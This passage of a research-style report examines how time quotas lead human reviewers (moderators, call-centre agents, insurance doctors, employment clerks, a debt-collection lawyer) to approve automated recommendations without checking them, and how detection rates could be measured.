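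Moderators can appeal an auditor's decision. In Phoenix this was known as "getting the point back", but Cognizant made it harder by requiring a subject expert to approve each appeal before the auditor saw it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024) reported that disputes with quality reviewers took up moderators' time and attention, and Julius described something similar at TikTok. An override can therefore take up a moderator's time twice, first during the review and then a week later in a dispute with an auditor, which the post's handle time is unlikely to include.

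Platforms still have a good reason to score agreement. A moderator's job is to apply the platform's rules, even when they differ from the moderator's own opinions. Miguel left up a post he found offensive, which called for autistic people to be sterilised, because the rules at the time did not protect autistic people as a group. Without some measure of agreement, a platform could not tell whether thousands of moderators were applying a rule consistently.

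Problems arise when moderators try to predict the auditor's decision instead of applying the rule. Lerner and Tetlock found that people who know what their audience wants to hear tend to adopt its view, and moderators often have a good idea of what their client wants. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator*, a worker at an Indian firm described receiving daily quality reports and said some clients were happy and others were not. An employee of a large video platform said the company had dropped its Indian team because the team's idea of sexual content differed from the company's. If the client usually agrees with the software, accepting its decision is a safe way to please the client.

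TikTok's London staff labelled videos that the company used to correct and train its automated detection, according to Gebrekidan. If a moderator accepts a wrong flag and the auditor agrees, the company would have a record of two people confirming the mistake, and the video could enter the training data with the wrong label. The next version of the software would then be more likely to repeat the mistake.

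### What automation leaves for people

Platforms are automating more of these decisions. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that by June 2026 AI was doing half of Meta's content review, and the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff. TikTok told Wootton-Cane that automation identified and took down 91% of the content the platform removed for breaking its rules. Nobody had to approve those removals in advance, so they are not default approvals.

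Automation still affects the people who remain, because it usually takes the easy cases first. The moderator in an earlier example cleared 1,400 easy items in ten seconds each and had almost two and a half minutes for each of 100 hard ones. Suppose software now handles half of the easy items and the employer keeps the quota at 1,500. The moderator's 1,500 items then include about 188 hard ones, and the time for each falls to 84 seconds, little more than half of what it was.

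In November 2026, Meta employees said that "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, were trying to moderate the company's platforms (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They said the AI systems often removed posts they should have left up, and had particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English. Meta rejected the criticism, saying that in its latest tests the newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against violating content and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users could appeal.

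Both could be right, since a system can do better on average but worse in Amharic or Tamil. If the human reviewers in Meta's comparison were deciding a post every 20 seconds, some of the software's advantage may come from the quota, because people with more time might have done better. If Meta counted mistakes by comparing decisions with those of its auditors, the result also has the same weakness as Miguel's accuracy score.

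Few studies have directly examined moderators with quotas confirming decisions that software has filled in. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, announced research into how platforms should use language models for moderation. The yellow highlighting in India is among the closest examples of this arrangement that researchers have observed in use so far.

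### People who rate AI answers

Companies that build chatbots pay people to judge the answers, often against a timer. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that contractors had as little as three minutes to check some answers from Google's chatbot. A specialist told the Aapti Institute about a limit of 50 seconds per task, though it is unclear whether this applied to rating AI output. Equidem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* draws on interviews with 113 workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, including some whose employers worked for OpenAI, but it is mainly about how the work harms them. A rater who has no time to check the facts in a well-written answer can mark it as accurate and move on, much as a reviewer can approve an automated recommendation without checking it. A chatbot trained on these scores may then learn to write convincingly whether or not it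 is right. This risk is plausible, but although these accounts document the time limits, they don't show how many false answers the raters approved.

### Who agrees to talk

The interview studies are small, and confidentiality agreements make larger ones difficult. The dozen people Newton interviewed had all promised not to discuss their work or even name Facebook as the client. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who took part in a study of European moderators, told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that their contracts were "NDAs disguised as work contracts". In *Within and Without*, Ahmad (2019) describes how hard it was to find participants in India, where many people in the industry did not recognise the term "content moderation". No international platform took part in her study.

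Platforms give some respectable reasons for secrecy, such as protecting moderators from angry users and stopping people from learning how to evade the rules. But because of this secrecy, researchers mostly hear from workers who are unhappy enough to take a risk, or who have already left.

Facebook's attempt to provide balance had the opposite problem, because the five volunteers it invited Newton to meet in Phoenix told him they felt safe and supported while their boss sat beside them. One said that most of what he reviewed was very mild. That may well be true, since TBIJ (2025), a British investigative newsroom whose reporter has interviewed moderators, also described much of what they see as mundane. This matters for default approval because a moderator who has seen a long run of harmless posts has little reason to expect that the next one needs care.

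UNI Global Union's larger survey, *The People Behind the Screens*, collected answers from 206 moderators around the world, and 81% said their employer should do more to support their mental health. But a survey cannot easily measure default approval, because moderators who accept flags without checking do not know how many were wrong.

In *Delete or not to Delete*, researchers imitated a moderator's work by assessing 1,600 pieces of content against the law and Meta's rules. A similar set could provide the known answers for a test in which some moderators work at their usual pace and others have twice the time, all with the software's highlighting switched on.

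## Workplace studies: call centres

Call-centre agents also work under time limits, but unlike moderators they talk to the person their decision affects. A customer who gets a wrong answer can object at once. Claims review lacks this safeguard, which works only when the customer can tell that the answer is wrong.

### What handle time includes

Call centres usually calculate average handle time as

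(talk time + hold time + after-call work) / number of calls

Hold time is the time the customer waits while the agent looks something up or asks a colleague. After-call work is what the agent does after the customer hangs up, such as writing notes. If ten calls take 45 minutes of talking, 5 of holding and 10 of after-call work, the average handle time is six minutes. To bring that down to five and a half minutes, the agent must save five minutes over the ten calls. Customers partly control how long they talk, and hold time depends on what the agent knows. The easiest way to save the five minutes is to spend half as long on the notes, because nobody is waiting to read them.

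Agents can shorten their handle time without rushing. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studied a financial services company that used AI feedback on agents' calls to guide their training. Handle time fell by 10%, and by more among newer agents, who put customers on hold less.

Managers timed calls long before AI could suggest answers. *An assembly line in the head* (Taylor and Bain, 1999) compared the work to a production line because finishing one call immediately brings the next. Woodcock (2015) developed the comparison in a thesis based on fieldwork in a call centre. But *Entrapped by the 'electronic panopticon'?* (Bain and Taylor, 2000) disputed the idea that constant electronic surveillance leaves agents unable to resist. *Work organization, control and the experience of work in call centres*, by Taylor, Mulvey and colleagues,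 examined nine kinds of work in two call centres and rejected the view that call centres are all alike. One employer may enforce a handle time with countdown timers, league tables and bonuses, while another may use it only for planning.

### When following suggestions helps

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most worked in the Philippines. An AI assistant suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had just received it with colleagues who did not have it yet.

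| Measure | Average before | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 (8.5%) |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 (15%) |
| Share of chats that solved the problem | 82% | +1.3 points (could be chance) |
| Customer satisfaction score | 80 | almost none |

On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions, counting replies they typed themselves that closely resembled a suggestion. Productivity rose about 10% among the fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions in their first month, and almost 25% among the fifth who followed the most. Some of this difference may have arisen because the agents with the most to gain were also the most willing to follow suggestions.

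Following the assistant's suggestions helped because its developers had trained it on past chats, marking those by the company's best agents, so a new agent who sent a suggestion was often copying a better colleague. With the assistant, less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30% more problems per hour, and agents with two months' experience did as well as those with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

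Not all agreement with an automated assistant should be treated as failure. If the assistant's suggestions would solve 80 problems out of 100, a beginner who could solve 70 alone would solve ten more by sending every suggestion unread, while an expert who could solve 90 alone would solve ten fewer.

At least some agents seem to have read what they sent. When the assistant broke down, agents who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than before they had it, while those who had often ignored it did not. Agents who had clicked without reading would probably have learned much less. But the breakdowns were rare, and for those periods the researchers could measure only how long chats took, not whether the agents solved the customer's problem.

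More worryingly, the most skilled agents' chats became slightly less likely to solve the problem and satisfied customers slightly less, yet these agents followed the assistant more over time, as their colleagues did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant may have distracted them, or that they followed its suggestions because doing so was quicker and less tiring. The second explanation would be close to default approval. Agents also had a financial reason to hurry, because an estimated 20 to 40% of their pay came from bonuses based partly on chats per hour. But the researchers did not compare agents under tighter and looser targets, so the study cannot show that time pressure caused the decline.

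### Suggested refunds and exchanges

A randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba gives more detail on how agents handle suggestions. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, followed 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job for four weeks in early 2024. The company gave about half of them an assistant for chats about refunds, exchanges, repairs and similar problems. At the start of a chat, the assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it.

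Agents could send a suggestion with one click, but to change it they had to copy it into the chat box and edit it. Agents with the lowest customer ratings took an average of 7.7 seconds to accept or reject a suggestion, and those with the highest took 6.4 seconds. Agents typed for about 105 seconds per chat and sent nearly 12 messages, or roughly nine seconds of typing per message. Writing a reply from scratch could therefore more than double the time an agent spent on a message.

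Agents used the assistant in 21.5% of chats. They sent its suggestions unchanged in 17.1% of chats and edited them in 4.4%, so about four-fifths of the suggestions they used went out as written. Over the four weeks, they sent more suggestions unchanged but did not edit more. This could mean that they were checking less, or that they had learned which suggestions were sound.

A stronger sign of weak checking is that agents were not much more likely to use a suggestion that fitted the problem than one that didn't. The researchers compared the problem the assistant had identified with the one the agent recorded at the end of the chat. The lowest-rated agents used 40.4% of suggestions when the two matched and 37.0% when they did not. The highest-rated agents used 19.7% and 15.5%. But agents knew more at the end of a chat than when the suggestion appeared, so some mismatched suggestions may have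 looked reasonable at the time.

Alibaba agents used the assistant less when they had more chats open, contrary to what we would expect if time pressure always made people agree. In Snyder and colleagues' joke experiment, by contrast, people followed the algorithm more when the queue was busier. The results may differ because participants in that experiment had to choose a joke either way, whereas Alibaba agents could ignore the assistant's message box. Agents who usually handled more chats at once also tended to use the assistant less, so the Alibaba pattern may partly reflect differences between agents rather than the effect of being busy.

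With the assistant, agents identified the problem 3.2 seconds sooner and finished chats 5.7 seconds sooner, out of nearly eight minutes. Customers gave slightly higher ratings, but just as many came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues note that the assistant gave agents no new power to solve problems. Sellers or internal systems also had to approve proposed solutions, and this check could catch a refund that should not go ahead. It might not catch a wrongly suggested refusal, because there would be nothing to approve.

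As in the American study, the best agents did worse with the assistant. Their average rating fell by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and slightly more of their customers came back. Overreliance is an unlikely cause, since they used the assistant in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest-rated agents. The researchers think it disrupted how the agents divided their attention between customers. When these agents used it, they spent longer in other chats before returning and replied more slowly. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, but it shows that quality can decline after AI is introduced for reasons other than default approval.

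Handle time is also harder to interpret for chats. The average Alibaba chat lasted 466 seconds, but the agent spent 181 of those seconds in other chats. A manager who looked only at the total would overestimate how long the agent had to consider the suggestion.

### Automatic notes

At the holiday rental company Airbnb, software writes notes during a case, and each note stays on the record unless the agent changes it, so accepting one can take no time. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, report that writing notes fell from 10% of agents' time to 3%. On a six-minute call, that would be a drop from 36 seconds to 11. If an employer then cut the allowed handle time by those 25 seconds, agents would have no extra time to check the notes.

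Total working time fell by 3% compared with sites that received a single summary at the end of a conversation. It fell by up to 9% in cases involving three or more agents, partly because later agents could read the notes instead of the whole conversation. Relying on the notes also makes mistakes more serious, because an agent who reads a wrong note may never see what the customer said. The software uses existing notes to write new ones, so an error that an agent leaves in place can affect the rest of the record.

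But a busy agent who leaves the software's note unedited may still end up with a better record than one written by hand. The software's notes scored 0.87 for completeness, compared with 0.62 for agents' own. The occasional false statement is hard to spot. Wu and colleagues had people check 522 AI-written summaries and compared their answers with an expert's. The results imply that about 25 summaries contained something untrue and that the checkers caught 46% of them, even after the researchers combined three rounds of checking by majority vote. The language model GPT-4o caught 73%. Agents with another customer waiting would probably catch fewer than people whose only task was to check.

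Correcting a draft can also take longer than writing one. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 agents at a Chinese power company, where software drafts the record of each call. A team leader said that typing a sentence or two might be quicker than trimming a draft. The software also fills in the customer's address and uses it to choose the local supply unit, which affects who gets the job. Changing the address takes several steps in a separate window. The team leader said that accepting the defaults without checking would cause "many errors".

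An agent in a hurry therefore has a clear reason to leave the address as it is, but the agents described in the interviews check and correct it. The interviews are evidence that correction takes effort, but they do not show that agents have stopped doing it. Agents who skip the check may be reluctant to tell an interviewer.

### Pressure to follow the software

Surveys of call-centre workers are much larger, but they mostly measure stress and monitoring. *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) reports a survey of 2,100 members of the Communications Workers of America, a union, about the causes of stress at work. *AI in contact centers* (Doellgast, O'Brady and others, 2023) covers the same subject. In 2023 the union also surveyed nearly 3,000 call-centre members with Cornell and McMaster universities. *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce* (Salaam), by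 the union's secretary-treasurer, summarises the results for US senators. Most respondents said that automated feedback on their calls made their stress worse, and similar shares said it did not improve customer service, but tools that helped them find information were associated with higher job satisfaction.

The respondents all belonged to one union, which was campaigning for limits on such software, so they may not be typical. The survey also found that greater use of AI was associated with faster work and more discipline based on monitoring. This supports the claim that agents are under time pressure, but it does not show how often they passed on a wrong suggestion because they had no time to check it.

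The same is true of recent press reports. Downes (2025) quotes a passage in which the Filipino agent whose AI "co-pilot" makes suggestions during timed calls said "I have to please the AI". Nearshore Americas, a trade publication, described another agent who used to take 30 calls in an eight-hour shift and now takes that many before lunch. If lunch comes after four hours, the average time per call has fallen from 16 minutes to eight. But the two figures come from different jobs, and the calls in the second may have been simpler.

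Some agents follow the software because their employers require it. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* describes customer service agents in India whose software suggests solutions during calls and chats. Some employers told agents to treat these as suggestions, while others expected them to comply except, perhaps, in extreme circumstances. Agents in both groups remembered suggestions they had judged wrong. Some employers also used the software's assessment of calls in performance reviews, which can directly reward agreement, much as moderators' accuracy scores do.

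Salaam told the senators that agents can also be disciplined for following prompts, which often recommend solutions that may break company policy. By contrast, Futurism described an agent whose employer threatened to dismiss anyone who departed from the script. An agent in that position may recognise a bad answer immediately and still read it out.

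## Operating statistics: what seconds per case and override rates prove

An employer's computers log every decision, while interviews reach a few dozen workers at a time. These logs usually yield two figures, the average time per case and the override rate. The best-known average time per case comes from PxDx, the system Cigna uses to deny certain claims in bulk.

### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

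Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system uses a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for each. When a doctor bills for one of them, software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code and pays the claim if they match. If they don't, the claim goes to a Cigna medical director as a proposed denial. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the medical directors signed these denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

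Company records showed more than 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in all. A former Cigna doctor described spending 10 seconds on 50 claims, or 0.2 seconds each. Both figures could be right if the average includes opening each batch and waiting for the screen, or if other doctors were slower.

Three medical directors signed most of the denials. In January and February 2022, one denied 121,000 claims and the other two more than 80,000 and 63,000. At 1.2 seconds per claim, the first director would have spent about 40 hours on them, or one working week out of eight. Even if that director had spent all eight weeks on these claims, each would have received less than ten seconds.

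Cigna designed the system this way to save money. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built it, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that reviewing them by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. An ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had previously paid many small bills.

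In a 2014 company presentation, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the denials were worth making only if doctors spent almost no time on them. At four minutes per claim, the handle time on Cigna's dashboard for approving treatment in advance, 300,000 claims would have kept more than 60 doctors busy full-time for two months. PxDx is therefore weak evidence about quotas, which shorten a review that the employer at least intends to take place.

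### Cigna's rebuttal

Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It said PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening, and applies only after treatment, so nobody goes without care. The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and the denials make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. A doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code and be paid automatically. Doctors in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a claim that PxDx denies.

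Most of this fits ProPublica's figures. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6%, the software checked about five million claims in those two months. But we can't learn anything about default approval from the 94%, because no doctor had to sign those claims.

In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described the software as "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". Comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one. The label makes little difference, since a doctor can approve a simple program's output by default as easily as a complicated one's.

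Neither of Cigna's statements disputes the 1.2 seconds, so the disagreement is about what the doctors did. Cigna said its medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match. One charitable explanation is that the doctors were checking the rule. If all 50 claims in a batch paired the same test with the same diagnosis, a doctor would need to consider that pairing only once, and a minute might be enough for the whole batch. But the doctor would still not know whether a particular patient had a good reason for the test.

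Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had persistent bone pain. His physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for the test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, though he could hardly have had one without a test. An outside reviewer then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

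### What the seconds rule out

At an average of 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors could have read almost none of the files. If signing took 0.2 seconds per claim, as the former doctor described, signing 300,000 denials would have taken about 17 of the 100 hours. In the other 83 hours, the doctors could have read about 1,000 files at five minutes each, or one in 300.

The time the doctors spent does not show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. They would have taken the same 100 hours whether the proposed denials were right 99% of the time, with 3,000 wrong, or 80% of the time, with 60,000 wrong.

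Knowing the error rate as well would allow a stronger conclusion. With 60,000 wrong denials, doctors who read 1,000 files could have caught at most 1,000 errors, a detection rate below 2%. With 3,000 wrong denials, the limit would be 33%, but they could reach it only if every file they read was a wrong denial.

How many seconds a review needs also depends on what the reviewer has to find out. In *Lavender* (2024), the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported that intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program of that name had marked as a militant in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Twenty seconds may be enough for that check, which would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man who merely had the same name as a militant.

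Abraham's anonymous sources also said that a sample check had found the program wrong in about 10% of cases. If that is correct, the reviewers' narrow check probably let most of the errors through. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that its analysts examine each target independently.

### What an override rate can hide

An override rate may seem to supply what the seconds leave out, because it counts how often reviewers actually disagreed. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong and d the detection rate. Reviewers also make mistakes in the other direction, so let f be the share of right recommendations that they override. Correct overrides then make up pd of all cases and mistaken ones (1 − p)f, which gives an override rate of

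r = pd + (1 − p)f

If reviewers never override a correct recommendation, f is 0 and the override rate is pd. This is why the two imaginary offices described earlier both had an override rate of 2%, one with p = 2% and d = 100%, the other with p = 20% and d = 10%.

Mistaken overrides make the override rate even harder to interpret. If a reviewer reads nothing and overrides one case in fifty at random, d and f are both 2%, and the formula gives an override rate of 2% whatever the value of p. An organisation that treated a minimum override rate as proof of human oversight could accept this reviewer's work.

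The override rate is still useful as a warning. If mistaken overrides are rare, a rate of 15% means that at least 15% of the software's recommendations are wrong. If the rate is near zero after a known fault in the software, many recommendations must be wrong and reviewers must be catching few of them.

### Jobseekers in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted jobseekers into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the German internet research institute HIIG, explains that the program used 24 pieces of information, each worth between 0 and 8 points. Some, such as age and length of unemployment, came from the person's registration. A clerk collected most of the rest in an interview, choosing from fixed answers on the screen.

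Clerks made the final decision and had to give reasons only for changing a profile. They changed fewer than 4% of profiles. This looks like default approval, especially since the clerks had heavy workloads and some of their managers discouraged overrides. But the rate would be just as low if clerks often corrected the program in a way that the log did not count.

According to HIIG, many clerks let the computer decide, while others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the jobseeker expected. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) examined why clerks who were critical of the algorithm still seldom overrode it. Policy and how the offices were organised both played a part, but clerks also worked around the program without openly correcting it.

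A clerk could change a jobseeker's profile without an override by changing an interview answer. Suppose the program would put ten out of 100 people in the wrong profile, and a clerk fixes six by choosing different answers and two by overriding the result. The logged override rate is 2%, although the clerk corrected eight of the ten errors. A clerk who picks answers to please a jobseeker may also turn a suitable profile into an unsuitable one, and the log will record that as agreement too.

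More fundamentally, nobody in the Polish case had established what counted as a wrong profile. The law called for help suited to each person's needs, but the labour ministry adjusted the scoring to produce fixed proportions, at first 20% of jobseekers in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. A clerk could therefore confirm a profile that was correct under the formula but unsuitable for the person, and p would depend on which standard a researcher chose.

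The choice of profile mattered because the third gave people almost no access to the usual training and job programmes. According to HIIG, 33% of jobseekers were in it. If a tenth of them belonged in another profile, correcting those cases alone would have produced an override rate of 3.3%. The actual rate of under 4% could therefore mean that careful clerks were checking a fairly accurate program, or that clerks corrected only a small share of a much larger number of errors.

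### A four-second review in court

In at least one lawsuit, the time a reviewer spent on a single case became evidence. Pressler and Pressler, a New Jersey debt-collection law firm, sued Daniel Bock over a credit card balance of about $8,000. Software and staff without legal training had screened the claim, checking, for example, that Bock was not dead or bankrupt. They had also filled in the complaint that would begin the suit.

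The complaint then went into a queue for the one lawyer who approved such cases in New Jersey. He viewed the complaint on one monitor and a summary of the data on another, then typed "GD", for "good", to sign it. The firm's computer records showed that Bock's file was open for four seconds. The lawyer reviewed 673 complaints that day and rejected ten, an override rate of 1.5%.

Bock sued the firm under a federal law against misleading debt collection. Judge Kevin McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, ruled in his favour. He accepted that reasonable people could disagree about how much review a lawyer owes, but wrote that "a four-second scan is not it". He thought four seconds was too short to read the complaint carefully, let alone look into the claim behind it.

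McNulty also relied on the undisputed fact that nobody at the firm had looked at Bock's card agreement or at the contract that transferred the debt to the firm's client, although the complaint stated that the client owned the debt. He added that he might have given the four seconds less weight if the lawyer had learned these facts in some other way. That limit on time as evidence is sensible, because a reviewer may already know a file from an earlier stage.

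The same facts help to interpret the ten rejections. Earlier screening had removed many faulty claims, so a low override rate was unsurprising for problems such as bankruptcy. But no person or program at the firm checked who owned the debt, so ownership errors were almost never detected at any stage, and no override rate could have revealed this.

Time spent on a particular file is better evidence than the number of files. McNulty discussed a Maryland case in which the same lawyer had been counsel in about 11,668 other collection suits. The judge dismissed the claim because it contained too little about how the lawyer and the firm reviewed their cases. A large total may reflect several years of work or a lot of help from colleagues, but there are few innocent explanations for spending four seconds on one file.

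It is less clear whether a shortage of time caused the hurried review. At four seconds per file, the lawyer would have finished all 673 in 45 minutes. An eight-hour day would have allowed about 43 seconds for each. McNulty's account of the firm's procedure includes no quota, though the firm said debt collection was a competitive business and called its standardised method its "secret sauce".

The firm broke the law because the lawyer's signature implied that a lawyer had been meaningfully involved, so the ruling also did not depend on whether the recommendation was wrong. Bock at first said he was not aware of the bill and asked for evidence of the debt, but he then settled the debt case for $3,000. The firm later argued that he did not deny owing the money. Proof that no real check had taken place was enough for Bock to win, but a researcher would need to know how many of the other 662 approved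 complaints were faulty to calculate the detection rate.

The firm appealed. At the 2015 hearing, Bock's lawyer called four seconds "the functional equivalent of zero", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Third Circuit Mulls Over Definition of Meaningful Attorney Involvement* (2015). The judges seemed worried about having to define how much review would be enough.

Judge Rendell (2016), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, left open whether four seconds of review can ever be enough. A recent Supreme Court decision had made it necessary to settle first whether Bock had suffered a concrete enough harm to sue, so the case was sent back on that question. Judge McNulty (2017), in the same case, found that he had and restored the judgment, for which the two sides had agreed damages of $1,000.

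### Why reversals on appeal mislead

Appeals seem to offer a direct way to count wrong decisions. The American health policy organisation KFF reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for advance approval that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

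The reversals amount to only about 380,000 cases, or 9% of the denials, and nobody reconsidered 88.5% of them, so the figures don't show that four-fifths of all denials were wrong. People may be more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a determined doctor, in which case the unchallenged denials were sounder than the rest. Or people may not appeal because they are ill, confused or unable to wait, which has little to do with whether the denial was right.

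The next table shows how much depends on the denials that nobody appealed. It counts every reversed denial as wrong and every denial the insurers upheld as right.

| Wrong denials among those not appealed | Wrong denials among all denials |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 80.7% | 81% |

Appeal outcomes are doubtful evidence of whether the original denial was right. KFF points out that some requests succeed on appeal only because the doctor supplies a document missing from the original request, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse on the evidence available. An insurer can also uphold a wrong denial, as Cigna did with van Terheyden's blood test.

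Reversal rates also depend on the rules for appeals. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials. The figure was 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace.

This does not necessarily mean that first reviews in Medicare Advantage were worse. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Government inspectors have suggested that this encourages these insurers to examine appeals more carefully.

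The fall from 80.7% to 67% also does not show that reviewers improved, because the newer figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers and KFF weighted it by enrolment. The insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so a high percentage could represent a few cases or many thousands.

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. In 2024, Kaiser Permanente reversed 51% of the denials that people appealed, and Centene reversed 95.5%. Kaiser's patients appealed only 1.6% of denials, so Kaiser reversed fewer than one in 100 of all its denials. Its lower reversal rate could reflect better decisions, stricter handling of appeals or an unusual group of people who appealed.

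Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials. A doctor's office can also get a claim paid without an appeal by resubmitting it with a new code, so that correction may never appear in the reversal rate. If employers judged hurried reviewers mainly by their reversals, the reviewers would have little reason to worry about small claims like these.

### How to measure the detection rate

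Employers can use planted errors to reward careful checking, and the share of them that reviewers change is the most direct measure of detection. Airport software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the detection rate for that kind of error is 40%, with a margin of about ten percentage points. With 20 planted errors, the margin would be about 21 points.

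Planted errors have to resemble the software's real ones. In the experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, extra time seemed to help people catch errors the researchers created but few of the errors the software made on its own. An employer could avoid this problem by reusing old cases that the software is known to have gotten wrong, with names and dates changed. It must also stop the planted decisions before they take effect, so that no patient receives a false denial.

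Blind second review finds errors in real cases rather than planted ones. The employer gives a random sample of finished cases, including those in which the reviewer agreed with the software, to experts who have plenty of time. The experts do not see the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, because they might otherwise agree with both, like the Facebook auditor who overlooks the same heroin advertisement as the moderator.

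Suppose the experts find that the recommendations were wrong in 50 of the sample's 500 cases. The first reviewers had overridden 15 of those 50, along with five recommendations that were right. The software's error rate is then 10%, the detection rate 30% and the rate of mistaken overrides about 1%. The employer's log would have shown only an override rate of 4%.

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, a sample has to include overrides as well as approvals. Worledge and colleagues rechecked 188 court files in which a judgment had gone through and found defects in some of them. That shows how often errors survived the review, but to calculate a detection rate, they would also have needed to know how many faulty requests the court attorneys had already stopped.

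The experts' own mistakes can distort the result. If they wrongly object to 5% of the 450 correct recommendations, they will count about 22 of them as errors, on top of the 50 real ones. The first reviewers will seem to have missed nearly all of those 22, so the measured detection rate will fall from 30% to about 21%. Having two experts judge each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce this problem but make the method expensive for long medical files.

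Time logs are cheaper, and much more informative when the employer sorts them by case difficulty. A reviewer who averages four minutes per case might spend one minute on simple claims and 20 on complicated ones, or four minutes on everything. Page count is a rough measure of difficulty, and disagreement between the blind experts is a better one. If reviewers spend no longer on a 200-page file than on a two-page one, they are probably not reading the long files.

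Recording which documents reviewers open also helps, because a reviewer cannot find an error that is visible only in the medical file without opening that file. If reviewers open 20% of files, chosen without regard to risk, they will catch at most about 20% of such errors, however carefully they read. Reviewers who are good at spotting suspicious cases could catch more.

Logs can overstate or understate the time a reviewer spends on a case. A file may stay open while the reviewer answers the phone, or the reviewer may consult a paper copy that the computer does not track. If managers punish short times, people will leave files open for longer without reading them, much as TikTok's moderators had to keep moving the mouse. Planted errors are a useful check because leaving a file open does not help reviewers catch them.

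These measurements can show that the quota causes a low detection rate only if the employer repeats them with a different time limit. If reviewers caught 30% of errors at four minutes per case and 50% at eight, the shorter limit would account for 20 percentage points of the missed errors. The 50% still missed at eight minutes would need another explanation, such as poor training, missing records or too much trust in the software.

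## Laws and court cases: rules that a clinician must review each denial

American lawmakers have mostly made rules about who reviews health insurance decisions, and left insurers to decide how to measure the reviewers' work. More than a dozen states now regulate the software that insurers use in coverage decisions, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an article for insurance staff. Most of these laws leave the final decision on a denial to a clinician. They usually apply to decisions about "medical necessity", meaning whether the patient needs the treatment.

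### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues, may make these decisions. The reviewer must consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and what the patient's own doctor recommended.

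In 2022, when Cigna's doctors were signing PxDx denials in batches, California already had the rule about who may deny care. The 2024 law added the limits on software and the list of things the reviewer must consider.

Several states passed similar laws in 2026, summarised in Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). The table compares five of these laws with three earlier ones.

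| State | Who decides or reviews a denial | What the reviewer must do | Limit on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | The insurer's medical director | Review each denial individually, using independent medical judgment | None |
| California | A licensed physician or other competent professional | Consider the doctor's recommendation, the medical history and the circumstances | Cannot deny, delay or modify care |
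| Nebraska | A physician, or sometimes another clinician in a similar field | Decide under a medical director's clinical direction | Cannot be the sole basis |
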